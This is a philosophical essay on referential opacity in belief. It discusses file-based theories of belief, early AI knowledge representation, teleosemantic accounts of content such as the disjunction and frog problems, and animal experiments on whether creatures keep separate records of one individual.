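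McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, replies that belief reports don't usually suggest that the believer would use the same words. In one example, a hotel clerk sees a rumpled philosopher named Larry and tells a guard to throw him out. It is true to say that the clerk believes that Larry is a street person, and nobody would conclude that the clerk knows Larry's name. McKinsey takes another example from Jonathan Berg, a Russellian. A viewer admiring Superman's disguise remarks that even clever Lois believes that Superman is a reporter. The remark is true, and it doesn't suggest that Lois would put it in those words. So the suggestion arises only if hearers already take the report to describe how Lois thinks of the man. On the Russellian theory, belief reports never describe this, and McKinsey finds it hard to believe that all competent speakers keep giving such sentences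 a meaning they can't have.

Stephen Schiffer raised a problem that seems even harder. People who know the story believe that Lois believes that Superman is strong, and also that she doesn't believe that Clark is strong. If the names are interchangeable, these two beliefs contradict each other. Ignorance can't explain the contradiction, as it can for Lois, because these people know that Clark is Superman.

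The storage view doesn't need the Russellian claim. Mark Crimmins and John Perry combined coarse contents with the ordinary judgement about reports by proposing that a report tacitly refers to the believer's way of thinking as well as to what she believes. "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is then false, because it tacitly refers to her Clark Kent file. This also solves Schiffer's problem, because the two reports about Lois concern different files and so don't conflict. One difficulty with the proposal is that nothing in the sentence seems to stand for the file. But it fits what people say much better than the claim that they are regularly wrong about what Lois believes.

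But a belief report can't be only about files. In an example of Devitt's, someone points at a horse and says that Tom believes that horse is a winner. Tom has never seen it, but he has seen another just like it and thinks *that* one is a winner. Although the report describes Tom's state of mind well enough to predict how he will behave, it is false because his belief is about the other horse.

### Machines that keep the distinction

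Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to write programs that reason about what people know. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, starts from three facts:

1. Pat knows Mike's telephone number.
2. Pat dialled Mike's telephone number.
3. Mary's telephone number is the same as Mike's.

It follows that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. A program that swaps equals for equals everywhere will wrongly draw the second conclusion, and one that never swaps them will miss the first.

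McCarthy's solution was to have one term for the number and another for the concept of the number. In his notation, *mike* is the man and *Mike* is the concept of him, while *Telephone Mike* is the concept of Mike's number. A function called *denot* takes a concept to the thing it is a concept of. The third fact then becomes:

*denot*(*Telephone Mary*) = *denot*(*Telephone Mike*)

The two concepts are not equal. Dialling relates Pat to a number, so the program can use the equation to replace one term for that number with the other. It can't do this for knowing, which relates Pat to a concept. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the program needs the further information that Pat knows the numbers are the same. This requires only ordinary logic, with no special rule against substitution.

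McCarthy's notation can also express transparent reports. The astronomer Kepler knew that nine is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. Astronomers in 1979 counted nine planets. So Kepler knew *of* the number of planets that it is composite, but he didn't know *that* the number of planets is composite. The notation has a separate formula for each kind of report. McCarthy declined to say what a concept is.

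Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, built the distinction into the structure of a memory. Their network of nodes joined by labelled arrows models what a thinker believes rather than the world. Each node stands for a different way of thinking of something. The morning star and the evening star therefore have separate nodes, and a third node records that they are the same object. Opacity is the norm, as in the store with two files, and information can pass from one node to the other only when a rule allows it.

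In the main example, Pat knows Mike's phone number, Ed dials it, and Tony correctly believes that it is the same as Mary's. The rules let the network infer that Ed dials Mary's number, because dialling is transparent, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. The network doesn't infer that Tony knows either number, but because he is aware of the identity, if someone adds that he knows one, it infers that he knows the other, which is the merging test applied to a model of Tony.

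The network also makes a mistake that people don't make. It returns "yes" when asked whether Pat knows that Ed dials Mike's number, because it treats anyone who knows a thing as also knowing the facts attached to its node, including Ed's dialling but excluding identities. Maida and Shapiro could block this inference with special rules, but each new fact might then need another rule, which made working out what else somebody knows harder than keeping two ways of thinking apart.

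Maida and Shapiro explain why two nodes in a memory shouldn't always be merged when they turn out to stand for the same thing. If the morning star and the evening star had a single node, the network would represent John's not knowing that the morning star is the evening star in the same way as his not knowing that the morning star is the morning star. Anyone who wants to understand Lois needs two files on Superman, even after learning that he is Clark Kent. A person who learned from the start that Mike and Mary share a phone, because they live together, may have only one file for their number. To understand the sentence "Pete doesn't know that Mike's and Mary's numbers are the same", she would have to split that file, and Maida and Shapiro predict that this would make the sentence harder for her to understand.

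Some evidence suggests that people do merge their files when they have no such need. The psychologist John Anderson had people memorize sentences such as "The smart Russian is the tall lawyer", "The smart Russian cursed the salesgirl" and "The tall lawyer adopted the child". Their reaction times suggested that they copied facts from the weaker record to the stronger one, then gradually stopped using the weaker one. Maida and Shapiro expected the copying to stop if every sentence began with "John believes that", but they did not run the experiment.

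### The customer with two records

A mail-order company has two records for one customer, one under her maiden name and one under her married name. She buys a coat under her married name. A week later, the company's computer sends a letter addressed to her maiden name, offering a discount because she hasn't ordered anything for two years. Then someone records that the two names belong to one person, and the letters stop. The database has passed the merging test, but nobody would say that it had beliefs about her. If a database can show opacity, then opacity seems a poor mark of belief.

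The database doesn't seem to lack beliefs merely because a clerk had to notice the duplicate, whereas Lois can work out for herself who Clark is. A program could compare telephone numbers and link the records without a clerk, and it would be odd if that were enough to give the database beliefs. A better explanation is that the records are about the customer only because the company's staff use them that way. That may be right, but it concerns where the database's content comes from and gives no reason to deny its opacity.

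The example is consistent with the storage view. The view predicts opacity wherever a system can store information about one thing in two places, so it doesn't imply that opacity is a mark of belief. The database lacks most of what Stich called the functional role of belief. Its records don't combine with desires, and they have few effects other than causing letters to be sent.

If we accept the example, belief must require something more than error and opacity together. The database has no beliefs, yet it has opacity, and it can also have false content, if only the borrowed kind, because the customer's record can give the wrong address.

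### The thinker who knows every identity

Someone who knew every identity would know that Superman is Clark Kent and that gorse is furze, and would have worked out every equivalence in mathematics. Anything she learned under one label would be available to her under the others, so she would fail the first step of the merging test. But she would surely have beliefs. Each identity Lois learns makes her a little more like this person, and Lois still believes that Superman can fly after she finds out who he is.

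So belief doesn't require actual failures of substitution. Perhaps it requires only that they be possible, as a glass can be fragile and never break. If the all-knowing thinker links her files instead of merging them, her separate files make failure possible, since she would be in Lois's position if the links were cut. If she merges them completely, as Millikan would have it, the claim that failure is possible is harder to support, because it would have to rest on how she would have been if she had known less.

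We are unlikely to meet a mind that could never have two files on one thing. If Fodor is right that mental processes respond only to the form of symbols, those processes can't guarantee that two symbols stand for different things, because that depends on the world outside. Bertrand Russell wanted names that ruled out this kind of mistake, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he found them only for a person's own sense data and perhaps for the self. We encounter people, planets and shrubs at different times and in different guises, so anyone who learns about them piecemeal is liable to open a second file on the same thing.

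But the liability comes from learning piecemeal. The imagined mind could still be wrong about where Superman is, want his help, and set off in the wrong direction to find him. Its inability to take him for two people seems a poor reason to deny that its states are beliefs. If they are beliefs, we should expect opacity in nearly every believer, but it is not part of what makes a state a belief.

This limits what the merging test can show when a system doesn't get past the first step. The system may have only one way of representing the thing, or it may have two and already know that both represent the same thing. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to introduce the thing under two labels and make sure nothing reveals that both refer to it.

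## Can biological function settle which description a state represents?

Even on the storage view, a theory of content has to specify what a file is about and when an entry in it is false. Dretske and Millikan use biological functions to answer both questions. If functions don't settle what a state represents, the view that builds belief from natural signs has a problem even before it tries to explain Lois's beliefs, and the storage view loses its best account of false content.

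### The bird that avoids monarchs

Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat. A bird that eats a monarch finds it foul and quickly learns to avoid them. The viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch, and Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, take it to be harmless. Their argument needs only some harmless lookalike, so it doesn't matter whether viceroys actually are. They imagine a bird that has learned this way, although it has also eaten a viceroy or two and a monarch that contained no poison. Some state in the bird now makes it avoid certain butterflies. On Dretske's theory, that state is at least a simple belief, so it should have a definite content.

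Suppose the state comes on 15 times in a summer, in response to 10 noxious monarchs, 2 harmless monarchs and 3 viceroys.

| If the state means | 10 noxious monarchs | 2 harmless monarchs | 3 viceroys | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "noxious monarch" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| "monarch" | Right | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| "monarch or viceroy" | Right | Right | Right | 0 |

The bird behaves in exactly the same way whichever row is correct.

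According to Dretske, a state represents only the condition that explains why learning gave it control over behaviour. Only the noxious monarchs punished the bird, so by this rule the state means "noxious monarch", as in the first row, and was wrong five times.

Lockery and Stich reply with a rat that sometimes gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. By Dretske's rule, the rat's state should represent only the flashes during which pressing brings food. But surely the rat has learned about the light in general, since it also presses during the other flashes and can't tell the two kinds apart. By the same reasoning, the bird's state should represent all monarchs, because the bird can't tell the noxious ones from the rest. But it can't tell monarchs from viceroys either. If the content includes everything the bird can't tell apart, it covers whatever triggers the state,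 and the bird is never wrong.

This leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If the state's content covers everything that triggers it, error is impossible, but any narrower content seems arbitrary. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes "A or B", where B is a case that should have counted as an error. Mendelovici (2012) explains in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that if a state represents whatever causes it, anything that triggers it is automatically part of its content.

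One possible solution is to attribute two states to the bird. On a flash that brings no food, the rat seems to be right about the light and wrong about the food. The bird might likewise recognize a wing pattern and expect a foul taste. With the invented numbers, the recognition was correct all 15 times and the expectation was false 5 times, so we needn't choose between the first row and something close to the third. But we would need evidence that the bird has a separate expectation, and neither state means "monarch", the description a person with a field guide would give.

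People can have beliefs about kinds of things they can't reliably recognize. In an example from Lockery and Stich, Fred believes that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond, though he doesn't know how to tell diamonds from fakes. If the stone is glass, his belief is false, but it isn't obvious how a theory that ties content to what a creature can tell apart could account for this.

### Where the sensitivity test leads

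Dretske separated water from oxygen by testing what a child responds to. Applied to the bird, the same test favours the content that makes error impossible, which is a result Dretske wouldn't want. The bird turns away from viceroys, so its state responds to them too. The child would presumably call a glass of vodka "water" as well, but a teacher would correct her, whereas nothing corrects the bird because it never tastes the viceroys it avoids.

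Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a similar problem with a dog, Fido. When Clyde comes home drunk, he fumbles with the lock and then beats Fido, who has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's state indicates the sound, Clyde's fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness and the coming beating, and Stich finds nothing in the ordinary idea of function that determines which of these the state represents. An experiment could narrow the list. If Fido also hides when a sober visitor fumbles with the lock, but stays put when Clyde comes home drunk through an open door, he is responding to the sound. But he learned to hide because of the beatings, so a test that identifies what triggers a state may not identify what made the state useful.

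Location also causes trouble for Dretske's later, looser notion of a natural sign, which allows a state to indicate "monarch" where there are no viceroys, even if it would indicate only "monarch or viceroy" elsewhere. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives throughout a region where viceroys are common at one end, thin out towards the middle and are absent at the other end. No principled line separates the birds that represent "monarch or viceroy" from those that represent "monarch", so the theory doesn't determine whether a bird in the middle makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy.

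Dretske hoped that an animal with several ways of detecting a predator would escape such problems, since its alarm would correlate with the predator and not with any single cue. In the chapter *Covariance III*, the philosopher Robert Cummins objects that function plays no part in this solution, because the lack of a reliable correlation between the alarm and the single cue is enough to rule that cue out. Correlation also can't settle which of two lookalikes a state represents. If shrews trigger the state as readily as mice do, it correlates with mice-or-shrews, however many senses the animal uses.

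### What the frog was selected to catch

All these examples except the bacterium involve learning. Fodor made a parallel objection to theories that rely on evolution. A frog feeds by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that the small, dark, moving things in its pond are exactly the flies. Then a frog that snaps at flies gets the same meals as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't settle which description captures what the frog is after, and that a function derived from selection can't either.

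A natural answer is that evolution selected the frog's visual system *for* catching flies. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, replies that "selected for" is itself opaque. In his example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the ones with elaborate roots fetch the best prices. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so the theorist can appeal either to plain selection, which can't distinguish flies from small, dark, moving things, or to "selection for", which already has the opacity that the theory was supposed to explain.

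The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait if creatures with it survive and reproduce better, on average, than creatures without it. There is selection *for* the trait only if having it *causes* them to do better. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) defends the distinction with the example of a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. The round marbles are all red, and the square ones are all some other colour. Only red marbles get through, but they do so because they are round. Although the toy has no mind, there is still a fact about which property it selects for.

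Fodor accepted this about the toy because its mechanism settles the matter. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature shouldn't settle it too. Biologists think they have excellent evidence of selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT in farm pests, but Fodor's argument implies that no claim of selection for a trait is ever true. Fodor also doubted that there could be laws about which traits win, since many big animals are successful and so are many small ones. Sober replies that the laws have to include the circumstances. For example, the biologist Ronald Fisher showed that if mating is random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there is selection for having equal numbers of each and against having more daughters.

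Sober has the stronger argument here. The explanation of why mammals risk heart failure is opaque even though it isn't about anyone's mind. Causation makes it opaque, and does the same for "selected for", so a theory of content can use "selected for" without circularity. In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Shapiro (1992) argues that biology needs this opacity. A representation solves a problem for an animal only under some descriptions of what it represents, and he thinks foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food, could not generalize about animals otherwise.

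### When both properties did some work

Redness did nothing to get a marble through the hole, whereas the frog's ancestors got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* concludes that being food and being small, dark and moving are not mere accompaniments of each other, so Sober's distinction can't settle which one the frog's state represents. Karen Neander showed in 1995 how common it is for a trait to be selected for several connected effects. A gene might change the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so that the animal takes up more oxygen and can live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Evolution would select the gene for all of these effects.

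Some philosophers try to choose between descriptions by asking what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. If small dark things had not been flies, they say, frogs would have evolved to detect flies in some other way. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains why this departs from Sober's method. With marbles, we can imagine changing the colour while everything else stays the same, and the same marbles get through. But if flies weren't dark or weren't food, frogs would starve or evolve a different visual system. Asking what would have happened also makes content depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose a certain protein makes flies nourishing. Whether frogs represent flies or the protein would then depend on whether other animals containing it were too fast or too poisonous to catch. Goode and Griffiths, whose earlier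 criticism Artiga discusses, had argued that the reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If flies had not helped frogs to survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so the frog's state would mean "something that helps me survive and reproduce". Artiga adds that the same reasoning would give every other representation in nature the same content.

Neander's own solution starts from what the visual system can respond to. Evolution can select a system for a sensitivity only if the system has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for that sensitivity. On her theory, the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog isn't wrong when it snaps at a lead pellet. It can still be wrong in other cases, since a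 frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

Papineau reaches the opposite conclusion in *Teleosemantics*, where content depends on what makes the resulting behaviour succeed. No frog benefits from catching a speck of dirt, so the state represents a flying insect. Fodor could ask why it doesn't represent something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients. Papineau answers with Neander's idea of specific functions. The heart helps supply the body with oxygen, but so do the lungs, and if oxygen fails to arrive, the heart may not be at fault. Its specific function is to pump blood. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but fails to digest it, the fault lies in the stomach, not the system that aims the tongue. That system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal guiding it represents a flying insect.

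These theories support different rows of the table in the bird's case. On Neander's approach, the state responds to a wing pattern that monarchs and viceroys share, so it made no errors all summer. On Papineau's, avoiding a butterfly benefits the bird only when the butterfly is noxious, so the state was wrong five times. Each answer is justified if we accept its theory, but both are theories of function, so appealing to function alone doesn't settle which answer is right.

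The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the choice with an invented story. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and the snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things cause, and a liking for red. They climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, so the snorf don't catch them, and the mutation spreads. The state means "no snorf this way" if its benefits determine its content, and "red" if its causes do. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly walk over to it, and Pietroski thinks it absurd to say that they believed the place was free of snorf.

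Papineau answers that the story is persuasive only because we imagine the kimu using their sense of colour for many purposes. If a kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, then success in all these activities would depend on redness, and on his theory the state would mean "red". If the state only sends kimu uphill, away from the snorf, he sees nothing wrong with reading it as "no snorf this way". This reply is helpful because it implies that a state's content becomes more definite as the creature puts the state to more uses. By this measure, the content of a frog's visual states would be rather indefinite. Damage to a frog's visual system can remove its ability to catch prey but leave its ability to avoid obstacles, which suggests that each ability relies on separate information.

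We could also accept that some simple states have no single content, as Dennett does for all of them. Bergman defends a more limited version, on which the indeterminacy is real but need not extend to beliefs and desires. That would fit Papineau's point about the kimu. A theory of belief could allow a frog's states to have indeterminate content, but it could not so easily allow Fred's belief about the diamond to be equally about glass. Artiga's later paper *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, and philosophers still disagree about what the frog's state represents.

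Even if biological function could settle which description a state represents, theories based on it would allow for only some kinds of error. Mendelovici asks us to suppose that nothing is really coloured. Then our experiences of red are always false, and false in the same way, but they still help us find a red car in a car park. Theories that take a state's content from the conditions in which it was useful can't easily allow for such errors, because they treat those conditions as the ones in which the state is true.

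### Properties that never come apart

Fodor later argued that content is more fine-grained than any history of selection can be. Some properties occur together by natural law, such as having a heart and having a kidney, if we assume that no animal could have one without the other. Others occur together by logic, such as having three sides and having three angles. Fodor claimed that evolution could not select a response to one property in such a pair and not to the other, although we can easily think of one without the other.

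The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy depends on whether the two properties have the same causal powers. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so a system could be sensitive to hearts and not to kidneys, even if every animal had both, and evolution could select it for that sensitivity. This improves on Dretske's notion of information, which can't separate properties that a law ties together. If two properties have exactly the same causal powers, many philosophers would count them as one property. On that view, a theory of what a state refers to has nothing to separate, and any difference between thinking of three sides and thinking of three angles must come from the thinker, who may have two symbols for one property, or may have built one concept from the concept of a side and the other from the concept of an angle.

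The second half of this reply is a substantial concession that function doesn't explain the finest distinctions, which depend instead on vehicles and on how concepts are put together. This defeats the hope of explaining all of opacity through functions, though it doesn't hurt the storage view, on which content was never supposed to explain those distinctions.

In 1992, John Searle argued that no facts available from the outside could fix these distinctions. A thought presents its object under some aspects and not others, which Searle called its aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, for example, but anything he does to get water is also a way of getting H₂O. If he accepts when we offer him "water" and refuses when we offer him "H₂O", this settles what he wants only if he means by these words what we mean, and that is also a question about aspects. Searle thought that facts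 about the man's brain would not settle it either, because we would still have to infer the aspect from them. He concluded that only consciousness gives a thought its aspectual shape, and that an unconscious state can have one only if it could in principle become conscious.

Searle thought that there is a fact about what the man wants, and that no number of outside facts determines it. His argument may sound like Davidson's about the dog and the oak, but it doesn't rest on what observers can verify.

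A naturalist can agree that the man's behaviour towards water doesn't distinguish the two desires, and that the history of drinking doesn't either, since every ancestor who drank water drank H₂O. But the naturalist can cite other outside facts. Suppose the thirsty man ignores a bottle labelled "H₂O", learns only that H₂O is water, and then drinks from it. That is good evidence that he had two ways of thinking of one liquid. Searle could object that it doesn't show which of them was the thought of water. The naturalist would answer that one is connected to the man's concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, if he has them, and the other to his concepts of taps and rivers. Searle could then ask what makes a concept the concept of hydrogen, and at some point the naturalist has to explain how the simplest concepts get their content without citing connections to other concepts, which brings back the dispute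 about the frog.

Consciousness may not do any better. Papineau maintains in *Teleosemantics* that states with the same conscious properties could have represented different things, or nothing at all. Thirst seems to feel the same to a chemist who thinks of H₂O as to a child who thinks of water. Searle's argument is strong against the view that function alone can distinguish representing something as water from representing it as H₂O, but much weaker against a view that also considers how a thinker stores and combines information.

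The table below shows how far biological function can settle which description a state represents at each point on the scale of substitutions. Dretske's sensitivity test works for the first row, but nobody can run it on properties that always occur together.

| What changes places | Example | Does function separate them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property and a wider one that it brings with it | "is water" and "contains oxygen" | Yes | Some things have the second without the first, and the creature doesn't respond to them |
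| Properties that go together by accident, when only one had any effect | "is round" and "is red", said of the marbles | Yes | Only one of them explains the result |
| Properties that go together locally, when both had an effect | "is small, dark and moving" and "is a fly", said of the frog's prey | Disputed | Theories based on causes choose the first, and theories based on benefits choose the second |
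| Properties that go together by law | "has a heart" and "has a kidney" | Disputed | A system could be sensitive to only one if their causal powers differ, but Fodor denies that selection could tell them apart |
| Properties that go together by necessity | "has three sides" and "has three angles"; "is water" and "is H₂O" | No | If their causal powers are the same, the difference has to come from symbols or from the parts of concepts |
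| Names for one individual | "Superman" and "Clark Kent" | No | There is only one man for a state to have the function of tracking |

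## Do animals keep separate records of one thing?

If biological function can't separate Superman from Clark Kent, the difference between Lois's two sets of beliefs has to lie in how she stores them. Experiments could show whether any animal has two unconnected records of one individual, without having to settle what the animal understands about the beliefs of others.

The dog imagined earlier, who learned from a change of wind that the scratching animal he avoided by scent was the cat he chased by sight, would pass the merging test. The test's final step provides most of the evidence. If the wind had never changed, an observer would know only that the sight of the cat didn't make the dog expect scratches. The dog might have had one record of the cat by sight and another by scent, or he might have had no record of this cat by sight and chased it as he would chase any cat. From the outside,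 a failure to connect two records looks just like a failure to recognise the cat. But if the dog avoids the cat on sight after learning where the scent comes from, without being scratched again, then what he knew about the scent must have been available all along.

### Matching a voice to a body

The closest experiments concern animals that know an individual by more than one sense. *New research shows how horses recognise their neighbours* (University of Sussex, 2008) describes a test of 24 horses by Leanne Proops, Karen McComb and David Reby. Each horse watched a member of its herd walk past and disappear, then heard a call from a loudspeaker near the spot. The call came either from that horse or from another herd member. When it came from another herd member, the listeners turned towards the loudspeaker sooner and looked for longer, so they seem to have expected a particular voice. Large-billed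 crows react similarly when they see one group member and then hear another, but not when the birds are strangers.

An animal can make a match of this kind without recognising an individual. *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* describes a parent that recognises its offspring as its own but can't tell one member of the litter from another. Gouyet, Ringhofer and colleagues (2023) found in *Horses cross-modally recognize women and men* that horses can also match voices to faces by sex, so a horse that looks at the right person may have recognised only that a woman was speaking. This explanation is less likely when the horse has more familiar individuals to choose from. In a later experiment by Proops and McComb, which Scientific American describes in *Horse Hearers Know Who's Talking*, horses heard the voices of ten people they knew and looked sooner and longer at the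 right person.

If the horses recognise individuals, they have either one record with two labels or two records with a working link. That is nearly the opposite of opacity, since what a horse learns by hearing is also available to it when it sees. The result is still useful because a creature that never linked a voice to a body couldn't pass the last step of the merging test.

Adachi and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus Monkeys See Who They Hear*, looked for the same connection in a different way. They trained five male rhesus monkeys to watch a video of a monkey they lived with or near, and then to pick out that monkey's photograph from five by touching it. The training used 130 videos and no sounds. Only two monkeys adapted to the soundproof booth needed for the next stage. There, each watched a video, heard a call, waited 18 or 24 seconds and chose a photograph. In 300 trials per monkey, the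 call came from a different individual than the one in the video. When either monkey chose wrongly in these trials, it touched the caller's photograph more often than the one time in four expected by chance.

The experimenters rewarded every choice in these trials, right or wrong, so the monkeys had no reason to learn to follow the voices. The monkeys must have connected each voice with a face while living in the colony. The effect was small, and only one of the two monkeys chose more accurately when voice and video matched than when they didn't. But the monkeys did more than show surprise, because the voice led them to choose a particular face.

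### When the match fails

The failures are more interesting for opacity. *Cross-modal recognition of familiar conspecifics in goats* describes an experiment in which goats heard a recorded call from one of two other goats in view. If one of the two shared the listener's stable, the listener looked sooner and longer at whichever goat's call was played. If both were less familiar members of the herd, the listener showed no preference.

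Such a goat may know both herd members by sight and both voices by ear, but never have learned which voice belongs to which body. That would be the first step of the merging test. Or it may hear each call only as some goat's call, with no record of either voice. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would first have to show that the goat can tell the two voices apart and remembers something about each.

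The same difficulty arises with a bonobo named Kanzi, whom Carvajal and Krupenye (2025) tested in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*. Two caregivers hid behind two of three barriers. An experimenter then showed Kanzi a photograph of one of them and asked where she was. He pointed to the right barrier in 35 of 60 trials, where guessing would give about 20. When the barriers moved after the caregivers hid, he was right in 33 of 60, so he wasn't just pointing to where he had last seen each person.

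In another experiment, a curtain kept Kanzi from seeing which caregiver went behind which of two barriers, so he had to tell them apart by voice alone. He was right in 41 of 60 trials, against 30 expected by chance. Nearly all of the margin above chance came from one caregiver, whom he found in 25 of 30 trials. He found the other in 16 of 30, no better than chance. He had known the two women for about the same length of time, and he had had no trouble with the second woman's photograph before. When he could watch her hide, he had found her in 18 of 30 trials, against 10 expected by chance.

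So Kanzi had a usable record of the second caregiver by sight, but hearing her voice didn't give him access to it. This failure is one of the most suggestive in these experiments, but nobody checked whether he knew her voice. If he didn't, he simply failed to recognise her. Carvajal and Krupenye, who were not testing for opacity, suggest that he was better at identifying the first woman's voice.

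Kanzi's case is also hard to use as evidence on whether opacity needs language, because he had learned to use symbols and respond to spoken English. The experimenter said the caregiver's name each time she showed the photograph, so he may have connected the voice with the name as well as with the face. Four other bonobos at the same centre began the training, but none got far enough to take part.

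In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye report that Kanzi could identify where imaginary "juice" was after an experimenter pretended to pour it. To do that, he presumably had to keep the pretend juice separate from what he knew about the real containers. Lois's case is different because she takes both of her records to be fact.

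### How many things are in the box?

Someone who has two files on one thing has, in effect, counted it twice. Experiments on how animals count hidden objects are therefore relevant to how an animal comes to open a second file.

In the usual experiment, an animal sees one kind of object go into an empty box, then reaches in and finds another kind. If it searches longer than it would after finding the original object, it seems to think the box holds a second object. Human infants do this from about the age of one. Because the ability appears alongside early language, some psychologists suspected that it depended on words for kinds of things. Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008), in *Ape metaphysics*, tested great apes, which behaved much like the infants. Capuchin monkeys can do it too, according to Kersken, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Capuchin monkeys individuate objects based on spatio-temporal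 and property/kind information*, who measured both where the monkeys looked and where they reached.

A simpler possible explanation is that the ape expects a certain colour or taste, fails to find it and keeps looking for it, without thinking of one particular object as distinct from another. On this account, the ape has no files on objects, only a list of features it expects to find in the box.

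If the apes count objects, the experiments show that two appearances can lead a creature without language to conclude that there are two things. The apes are right in these experiments, but an experimenter could mislead an ape by showing it a piece of food, dyeing the food out of sight and showing it again. An ape that then searched for two pieces would have taken one thing for two, as Lois does. The experimenter could then let the ape watch the food being dyed, and see whether it stopped searching for the second piece.

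Whether the trick would work depends on how much apes rely on appearance to identify objects. People distinguish an object's deep properties from features that can change while it remains the same object, and *Apes are essentialists (2016)* examines whether apes do too. The better an ape is at tracking an object through a change of appearance, the harder it will be to make it open a second file for that object. An intelligent animal could therefore fail to show opacity in such a test because it had worked out that both appearances belonged to one object.

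### Rats that stop pressing a lever

Rats provide some of the best evidence that an animal can combine two things it has learned separately. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Later, with no lever available, some of them ate these pellets and then received an injection that made them ill. When the lever came back, they pressed it less than rats that had come to associate the illness with a different food. The lever produced nothing during this test, so the rats had to combine their earlier learning that pressing brought the pellets with their later association of the pellets with illness. They couldn't have learned from the test itself that pressing brought something unpleasant.

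A rat can combine the two only if it treats the pellets from the lever and the pellets that preceded the illness as the same food. It draws the kind of conclusion that Lois fails to draw. The experiment is evidence that rats make inferences and keep a shared record of the food, but the rats don't show the kind of failure that opacity requires.

A later experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine does contain a failure. Rats pressed a lever for a new food in a single session and then fell ill. At the next test they pressed as much as before, unless they had tasted the food again in between. At first sight this seems to include every part of the merging test, because the rats had acquired an aversion that didn't affect their use of the lever until they tasted the food again.

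But the second step of that test must show the animal only that the two records are of the same thing. The extra taste also lets the rat discover that the food is now disgusting, which is roughly how Dickinson and Balleine explained the result.

### Do the criteria for animal belief require opacity?

In 1990, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson drew on such experiments with rats to propose two tests of whether an animal's action is intentional in the ordinary sense, meaning that a belief and a desire explain it. An intentional action should change if it stops producing its outcome, because the animal has a belief about what the action does. It should also change if the outcome loses its value, because the animal acted to get something it wanted. A rat's lever pressing can pass both tests.

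Heyes and Dickinson argued that even walking up to food may not be an intentional action. They relied on an experiment in which Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. The chicks kept running towards the bowl, which drove it away, although retreating would have brought it closer.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff replied in 1995 that these criteria are too strict, and that scientists needn't confine the study of animals' beliefs and desires to the laboratory. They seem to be right that failing the first test proves little. Someone wearing goggles that swap left and right will reach the wrong way for a cup, perhaps many times, but she still wants the cup and has a belief about where it is. A chick might likewise have a belief about how to reach food that a few sessions with a rigged bowl can't change.

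Neither test requires opacity. A rat with a single complete record of the pellets could pass both, and so could a thinker who knew every identity. Allen and Bekoff ask for less, and they don't require opacity either.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, doubts that anyone needs to define intentionality before studying it. Early chemists couldn't have defined gold correctly, but they sorted samples by colour, density and hardness, compared them, and revised their categories as they learned about atoms. Allen recommends treating philosophers' accounts of intentionality as similarly provisional ways of sorting cases. He discusses three. On the first, a state has intentionality if it represents something and helps control behaviour. On the second, which is Millikan's, it must owe its existence to what such states did for the creature's ancestors. On the third, the creature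 must be able to tell how things seem from how they are. None of the three requires opacity, and Allen leaves readers to work out whether the representations in the first account are opaque.

The third is the most relevant here, and Allen illustrates it with an anecdote about vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males were less aggressive to an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when a metal sheet or a one-way mirror hid her. The mother could still see through the mirror, and when the experimenters let her out, she treated a male according to what she had seen. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than with the infant. They seem to have begun to suspect that they were being watched, although they could see nobody.

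People often catch such errors by checking one sense against another, as when they touch something that looks wet. This works only if they take what they see and what they touch to be the same thing, so it requires the same linking of records as the last step of the merging test. Opacity occurs where a creature has not yet linked its records of one thing, and even a creature that is generally good at catching its mistakes can have two unlinked records of one individual.

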